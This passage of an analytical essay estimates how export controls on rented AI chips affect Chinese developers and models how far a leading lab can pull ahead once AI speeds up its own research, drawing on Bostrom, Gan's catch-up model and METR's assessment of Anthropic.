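| Large clusters it already rents | The operator needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue |
| Less than the threshold, at data centres without links to one another | Open |
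| Data centres inside the US | Not covered, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this |
| Computing used only to recommend products, services or content | Open, if the exporter reports the arrangement |

The exception for recommendations could be large. DayOne runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, that have links to Chinese tenants. It gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs a lot of computing to recommend videos, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the same chips also train a language model.

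Chinese companies can still apply to buy some chips outright. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. But when ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

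The rule may not survive in its present form. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once doubted it had this authority. Congress has not passed the bill. Enforcement is also uncertain. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk expects some computing to keep reaching Chinese firms through such intermediaries.

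### How much the rule could slow Chinese developers

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing, and about a third of the computing in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. It estimates that the rented computing in those clusters is equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. These estimates are rough. In April, using an earlier estimation model, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of China's AI computing at more than a third.

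ChinaTalk expects China's supply of frontier computing to be a bit more than a month further behind by the end of 2028 for every tenth of the rented computing that the rule actually stops. At that rate, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of it to produce the six months in ChinaTalk's title. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in capability than in computing, because followers can also copy and distil.

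Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for the Business Times article. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model came as close to the frontier at release as before. With less computing to train on, the models might also start further behind.

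The forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule allows BIS to grant licences. Other developers are less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to Lin, said that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres, while others train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips.

### What Chinese factories can supply

Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips and would have to replace most of the lost computing. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers want. If each were as powerful as an H100, that year's output would equal a little over 60% of the frontier computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate.

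US controls on chip-making equipment prevent Huawei from simply making more chips, and the article puts China at least ten years behind the US in making the best ones. Huawei has tried to compensate by connecting very large numbers of weaker chips. Many of its latest chips are in a data centre in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest but has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

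Chinese developers are already short of computing. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November, including by capping the length of documents it accepts, to free chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

DeepSeek is also training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's chips, people familiar with the work said. Success would show that Chinese chips can support a training run at this scale, but Huawei may still be unable to make enough of them for everyone. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance.

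This uncertainty is central to the argument over whether chip controls work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the US does better if China stays dependent on American chips. Supporters of controls reply that China's leaders have already decided to become self-sufficient, so selling chips to China would not stop the effort. The controls may well speed it up, since executives at Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips. But even a faster effort won't produce large numbers of competitive chips soon, so the controls could deprive followers of several years of computing before helping a Chinese supplier catch up.

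### A tenfold gap in spending, measured in months

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI don't represent all of China, because Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger and have their own data centres. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap between the United States and China has not changed much over time. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and could widen as American developers get data centres with millions of chips each.

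The time a tenfold gap represents depends on how quickly training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. They also cite a study that found better image-recognition algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months.

The following example is illustrative. A leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $100 million, and neither budget changes. Better algorithms, which both developers use, cut the compute needed for any given level to a third each year. (This is the rate that Aschenbrenner assumed.) After *t* years, the follower's money goes 3ᵗ times as far as it did at the start, so it reaches the leader's old level when

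3ᵗ = 10, or *t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years,

which is about 25 months. If chips also double in computing per dollar every two years, the yearly improvement is 3 × √2, or about 4.2-fold, and the wait falls to 19 months.

This is the access effect. The performance effect helps the leader over the same 19 months, because its $1 billion also goes ten times as far, so at the end it is still ahead by a factor of ten. The same calculation for smaller gaps gives shorter waits:

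| Leader's budget relative to follower's | Better algorithms only | Better algorithms and cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 25 months | 19 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 13 months |
| 2.5 times | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 6 months |

### Why followers are only months behind

Open-weight models are three to seven months behind the public frontier by most measurements. In the table, that lag would match a follower with at least half the leader's budget, not a tenth of it.

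Part of the answer is that budgets have grown. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used for the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold a year. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, both keep up that pace, and algorithms improve threefold a year. The effective compute of each then grows twelvefold a year, so the leader was at the follower's present level only log 10 / log 12 years ago, or about 11 months.

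Distillation could account for much of what remains. If it cuts the compute needed to a quarter, which fits Epoch AI's guess, the lag in the growing-budget example falls from 11 months to about four and a half. This is within the observed range, but it depends on three uncertain inputs, and other combinations of values would fit equally well.

Total spending also exaggerates the leader's advantage in any one model. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, and it needs additional compute to serve customers. The models with the most training compute aren't always the best, either. Epoch AI gives the example of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, which it thinks used their training compute inefficiently. Tight budgets may also make followers more inventive. Zhipu AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion.

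Some of the discrepancy may instead come from measuring the lag as shorter than it is, since followers tune their models to known tests and leaders have stronger models they haven't released.

Controls on rented chips would hurt a follower most if they stopped its compute from growing. If the leader's compute kept growing fourfold a year and both developers' algorithms still improved threefold a year, the follower would take a year to make the progress the leader had made in about five and a quarter months. The follower's lag would therefore grow by almost seven months every year, even if the leader's models didn't help with research. That growth would depend on a government's decision and on the leader's ability to keep paying for more compute, and it would stop if the follower found another supplier.

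### When a small budget is eventually enough

Even a growing gap in compute may stop mattering for some purposes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines a scenario in which frontier developers increase their budgets exponentially while others spend a constant amount. The small spenders still benefit from better chips and algorithms, so their effective compute also grows exponentially, but more slowly. The paper calls the small spenders' models "meek models", after the biblical meek who inherit the earth.

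Write *P*(*C*) for the performance that a model gets from effective compute *C*. If the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor *b* each year and the small spender's by a smaller factor *a*, the gap after *t* years is

*P*(*b*ᵗ*C*₀) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*₀),

where *C*₀ is the compute both start with. If performance has an upper limit, as it does in recognising handwritten digits, the gap eventually shrinks to zero.

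Diminishing returns alone don't close the gap. If performance rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute (*P* = log *C*), each extra operation adds less than the one before, but the gap still grows by the same amount every year. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved performance measures without an upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, which itself grows very slowly.

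The same ability can therefore appear to be spreading or concentrating, depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. At that rate, a developer with ten times a rival's compute makes about 30% fewer errors. If the follower is wrong 10% of the time, the leader is wrong about 7% of the time, a gap of three percentage points. Once the follower's error rate falls to 1%, the leader's is about 0.7%, and the gap of 0.3 points barely shows on a test scored out of 100. But the leader still makes about 30% fewer errors, which is a large advantage in a job with hundreds of steps if a single error can ruin it.

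Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually serve almost as well as the best one. The other wants an agent to complete the longest possible task without help. Task length has no obvious upper limit, so this engineer keeps gaining from the largest models. Fogelson and colleagues expect frontier ability to spread widely in some fields and stay with a few rich developers in others.

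The proofs also don't establish how long catching up takes. At the growth rates used above, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year at the frontier and about 4.2-fold for a developer with a constant budget. If both start level and their prediction errors fall at the rate in the 90-fold estimate, the gap in error widens for more than three years, then narrows, falling to half its peak about nine years after the start. In that time, a leader could exploit its advantage, for example by using its models to find better algorithms that it doesn't share.

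## When AI does the research: a leader and follower model

A developer whose models do part of its research can progress faster without buying more chips, and it can keep the models' discoveries secret. Whether copying still limits its lead depends on how fast the leader improves, how fast followers improve through their own research, and how quickly they copy the leader's advances.

### Bostrom's comparison of the lag with the takeoff

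In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the leading AI project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. His answer depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader finishes it before the rival begins. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. If it lasts between a few months and a few years, either could happen.

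Lags between rivals in past technology races have varied widely. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, but the United States launched its first satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. An AI project with a four-month lead would finish a one-month takeoff before its rival started one. If takeoff lasted 18 months, the rival would start 14 months before the leader finished.

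This comparison treats the lag as fixed, but Bostrom also had a reason to expect the leader to pull away. He described a *crossover*, after which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. According to a reader's summary of the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), he thought progress would probably become exponential after this point, which makes a decisive advantage more likely even if the takeoff isn't fast. A follower that hasn't reached the crossover still depends mainly on its human staff, so each month of lag means a larger and larger gap in capability.

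The opposing view, which resembles Hanson's from 2008, is that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined, that trade and theft spread whatever it invents, and that weaker projects can band together against the strongest. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 AI Impacts essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, outlines this view and then argues against it. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew one of the essay's key arguments as "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. Settling the question requires estimating how much followers copy while the leader is speeding up.

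### Copying in proportion to the gap

Gan's model of November 2026 does this with one equation. Each month the follower gains *a* from its own research and a fixed fraction *δ* of the capability gap *G* from diffusion:

monthly progress = *a* + *δG*.

In the full model, *a* grows over time. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. Better models also speed up research. The takeoff runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, and by the end research is ten times as fast for the same compute. At full speed, the leader completes the takeoff in 18 months, with about 15 months spent on the first half of the capability scale and only three on the second.

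### How long a halted leader stays in front

Suppose the leader stops, and the follower's own research continues at a constant rate. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*).

If the gap was *G*₀ at the halt, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*) e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Let *u* = *δG*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The gap reaches zero when e^(*δt*) = 1 + *u*, so the catch-up time is

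*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*.

Gan compares this with the *raw lead*, the number of months the gap represented while both sides were moving. If the follower was keeping pace, both were advancing at *a* + *δG*₀, which equals *a*(1 + *u*). The raw lead was therefore *G*₀ / (*a*(1 + *u*)), or *u* / (*δ*(1 + *u*)). Dividing the catch-up time by this gives

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

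With *u* = 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9, or about 2, so a follower six months behind takes about twelve months to catch up. If the follower copies very little, *u* is near zero and the ratio is near 1, so it catches up in about six months.

The six and twelve months are scenario assumptions, not measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo belongs to, which proposed a raw lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve. Gan worked backwards from these numbers to find how much the follower must be copying:

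| Assumed raw lead | Catch-up time / raw lead | *u* | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

The share of progress that comes from copying is therefore very sensitive to a guess about the lead. The fitted follower is also much weaker than most real ones. Its own research is only as productive as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Some actual followers have around a tenth of the leader's compute, which under Gan's assumption about research compute gives about 32% of the leader's pace. Gan also tries followers that do their own research at 27% and 42% of the leader's pace, and they catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall between them, so a leader that counted on twelve months could be several months too optimistic.

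Gan also uses the model to compare ways of lengthening the catch-up time. Halving the diffusion rate, which represents better protection of algorithms, adds 2.9 months. Two other changes represent chip restrictions. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. The paper doesn't estimate how hard any of these changes would be to make.

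### When the leader keeps moving

If the leader advances at a constant speed *v* instead of stopping, the gap settles at (*v* − *a*)/*δ*. A leader that is faster but not accelerating therefore ends up with a fixed lead.

A leader that keeps accelerating does much better. In Gan's equations, solved with the paper's own settings for a race in which neither side pauses, the capability gap grows over 18 months from about 0.06 to about 0.64, on a scale where the whole takeoff is 1. The calendar lag falls from six months to a little under five over the same period, so anyone who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was catching up.

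A simpler version shows why. It is only an illustration and isn't part of Gan's paper. Let the leader's capability *L* grow at a monthly rate *g*. The follower's capability *F* grows at a rate *b* through its own research, and the follower also copies a fraction *δ* of the gap each month:

d*L*/d*t* = *gL*,

d*F*/d*t* = *bF* + *δ*(*L* − *F*).

If *r* = *F*/*L* is the follower's capability as a share of the leader's, these two equations give

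d*r*/d*t* = *δ* − (*δ* + *g* − *b*)*r*.

When *g* is greater than *b*, the share settles where the right-hand side is zero, at

*r* = *δ* / (*δ* + *g* − *b*).

The leader was at the follower's present level ln(1/*r*)/*g* months ago, which is the calendar lag. Take *g* = 0.116, so that the leader doubles about every six months, *b* = 0.058, so that the follower alone would double about once a year, and Gan's fitted *δ* of 0.106. Then raise *g* and leave the rest unchanged:

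| Leader's growth rate *g* | Follower's share of the leader's capability | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.116 | 65% | 3.8 months |
| 0.232 (doubled) | 38% | 4.2 months |
| 0.464 (four times) | 21% | 3.4 months |
| 1.16 (ten times) | 9% | 2.1 months |

The follower's lag in time can stay nearly the same while it falls further behind in capability. When *g* doubles, the follower drops from about two thirds of the leader's capability to a little more than a third, but the lag grows by less than two weeks. If *g* rises further, the lag shrinks, because the leader advances so much each month.

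Copying still matters a great deal. If secrecy halves *δ* at the original growth rates, the follower's share falls from 65% to 48% and its lag rises to 6.4 months. If *δ* is zero, the share keeps halving about every twelve months, the lag grows by half a month every month, and the lead compounds without limit.

If all three rates are constant and *δ* is above zero, the leader's proportional advantage eventually stops growing. The absolute gap still grows as the leader advances, but on an index that shows exponential growth as a straight line, a constant proportional lead appears as a fixed number of points. For the proportional lead to compound, AI would have to keep raising *g* faster than it raises *b* and *δ*, or leaders would have to make copying steadily harder.

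### How much AI has sped up the leaders

The best evidence on *g* comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for the assessment. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

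METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research, but cautioned that this share is uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace roughly 1.7-fold. In the illustration, doubling *g* and changing nothing else adds about two weeks to the lag. Published estimates of how far behind open models are differ by months, so a change that small could easily fail to show up in them.

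Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with people. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

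If research tasks were done one after another, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74) even if the 26% that Claude led took no time. For the speedup to be anywhere near METR's estimate, AI must also have saved a lot of time in the work that people still led.

Anthropic employees put the benefit much higher, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

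The twofold estimate also has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller benefit. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 35% of attempts to launch them. OpenAI also asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. If research speed rises with the square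 root of compute, as Gan assumes, losing 30% of compute slows research by 16%. If speed rises in direct proportion to compute, research slows by 30%. This implies that researchers considered the agents roughly equivalent to a 1.2- to 1.4-fold speed-up.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks mislead people about how well AI can do research. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. He used little data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. His criticism weakens forecasts of imminent full automation more than it weakens METR's estimate of how fast models have already improved.

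### Models that rivals cannot see

Much of the acceleration is in models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. METR examined three of them, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One finished training in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that all three were better than any model the public had seen when METR published its findings on 5 November. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump.

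Rivals can't distil an internal model or take its success as a cue to try the same thing, while the leader uses it to find methods for the next one. Suppose followers in the illustration can copy only what the leader had three months ago. Their lag then grows by exactly three months whatever the leader's speed, but they lose proportionally more capability when AI speeds up progress. The follower's share falls from 65% to 46% at the original growth rate, and from 38% to 19% at the doubled rate.

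Anthropic thinks its rivals could use what it knows. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive. If he is right, the methods behind the acceleration would spread once leaked, so secrecy protects the lead rather than any difficulty in using them.

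Secrecy may increase as research speeds up. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have made its models harder to steal by then. That would lower *δ* just as *g* rises. Companies' public reports of their own speed may also lag behind the actual pace. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

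### AI as an aid to followers

Followers also have AI tools. Rebuilding a known method is mostly coding and trial runs, and agents are good at such work when it has a clear test of success. Here the test is matching the leader's published score. Reproducing a method may therefore be easier to automate than discovering one. If so, AI would raise *δ* as well as *b*.

If AI doubles *g* and *b* but not *δ*, the follower in the illustration settles at 48% of the leader's capability, with a lag of 3.2 months. If it doubles all three, the follower returns to 65% and the lag halves to 1.9 months, because everything happens twice as fast. Faster research helps the leader pull away only if it speeds up the leader more than it speeds up followers and copying.

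The closest public test of what such tools can do is small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model to a set standard in the least time. Their 82 recorded improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to beat an already heavily optimised version, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 shortened the time by about 1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% reduction, though METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

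The result probably understates how much AI can help a follower. The volunteers had already found the easy improvements, whereas a follower rebuilding a known method still has to make all of them. Newer models may also do better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Any customer can use such models for research, subject to the owners' rules on building competing models.

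But good tools are expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A follower with 100 researchers who each used $2,400 worth on 250 working days would pay $60 million a year, or $575 million at the higher rate. The leader pays less for the same use because it runs its own models, on chips it owns or rents, and doesn't pay another developer's profit margin. Followers can run open-weight models instead, but those are some months behind the public models and further behind the internal ones.

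### Whether the acceleration can continue

If AI doubles the leader's growth rate once, followers drop to a lower share of the leader's level and stay there. The lead keeps growing only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose a new generation of models makes research 40% faster. If the following generation needs 30% more research, it takes about 7% less time than the one before. If it needs 50% more, it takes about 7% longer. With the same help from AI, the leader speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second.

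Tom Davidson, who studies AI-driven acceleration, examines each link in this loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Better models provide more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. Davidson considers METR's results strong evidence that better models provide more labour, but he is much less sure that more labour can replace compute. AI systems doing research can devise and code new experiments almost without limit, but they still need chips to run them.

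According to Davidson, the doubling of Anthropic's pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent almost any speed-up. It doesn't rule out a limit that appears later, after AI has made the existing experiments as efficient as possible. Some better algorithms may also show their advantage only in very large training runs, so a company couldn't find them just by thinking harder about small runs. Part of the recent acceleration may have come from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a time whether or not AI was doing the research.

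METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data severe enough to stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so other researchers can't judge how close any of them is.

### The case for a compounding lead

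A lead can compound even if copying never stops, because there may be a limit to how much a follower can take in. Both Gan's model and the simpler illustration assume that a follower twice as far behind copies twice as much. At the illustration's original growth rates, copying has to add about 6% of the follower's own capability each month to keep the follower's share steady. That figure rises to 17% when *g* doubles and to 110% when *g* is ten times as high.

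A real follower has to understand each method, adapt it and train a new model, all with limited staff and chips. Suppose it can gain at most 10% a month from copying. With its own research included, it can then grow by at most 15.8% a month. That is enough to hold its position against a leader growing at 11.6%, but not at 23.2%. Doubling the leader's speed would turn a stable lead into one that grows without limit. Nobody has measured the limit on copying, but Epoch AI's point that followers need time for each new training run suggests that one exists.

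The leader's own research capacity also gives it an advantage that copying can't remove. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower continues and overtakes it. The follower then has nobody to copy and advances at only 13% of the pace the leader would from the same position. The leader restarts with the compute it has accumulated and completes the takeoff first, less than four months later. This follower is the very weak one in Gan's main scenario, so a better-equipped one might stay ahead. But a follower that has caught up by copying may still be far less able to make new discoveries.

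A lead can also be decisive without compounding forever. In Gan's full-speed race, the follower copies throughout, yet by the end of the 18 months the leader is ahead by almost two thirds of the whole takeoff. If the leader can by then do something its rivals can't counter, it no longer matters that they would eventually have caught up by copying.

### The case against

The leader in these models is a single developer, but several companies are close to the frontier and use AI heavily in their research. OpenAI's agents are improving quickly too. If two or three companies speed up together, they may leave the rest of the world behind without any one of them pulling ahead of the others. To pull ahead, a company would need its AI to help it substantially more than its rivals' AI helps them. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether Anthropic has gained on OpenAI or merely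 kept up.

The difference between *g* and *b* may also be temporary. The research tools that speed up the leader are mostly general coding and reasoning models, which developers want to sell. When a company releases one, it can speed up research for every customer, including followers who couldn't have built it. If followers get each tool a few months after the leader, their growth rate also rises a few months later. The leader then stays ahead by the benefit of its newest tools, but its advantage grows without limit only if each new generation helps more than the last.

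A company could break this pattern by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose revenue it needs for chips. Compute limits would make this harder. If experiments become the bottleneck, a leader with very capable AI researchers but too few chips will slow down, while followers keep copying its earlier findings.

The leader may also choose to slow down. The Indian Express reports that during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. A slower leader gives followers more time to copy, and Gan's results show that the gap starts to shrink even if the leader never stops completely. But when METR published its assessment, no government had imposed such a slowdown, and Anthropic was still speeding up.
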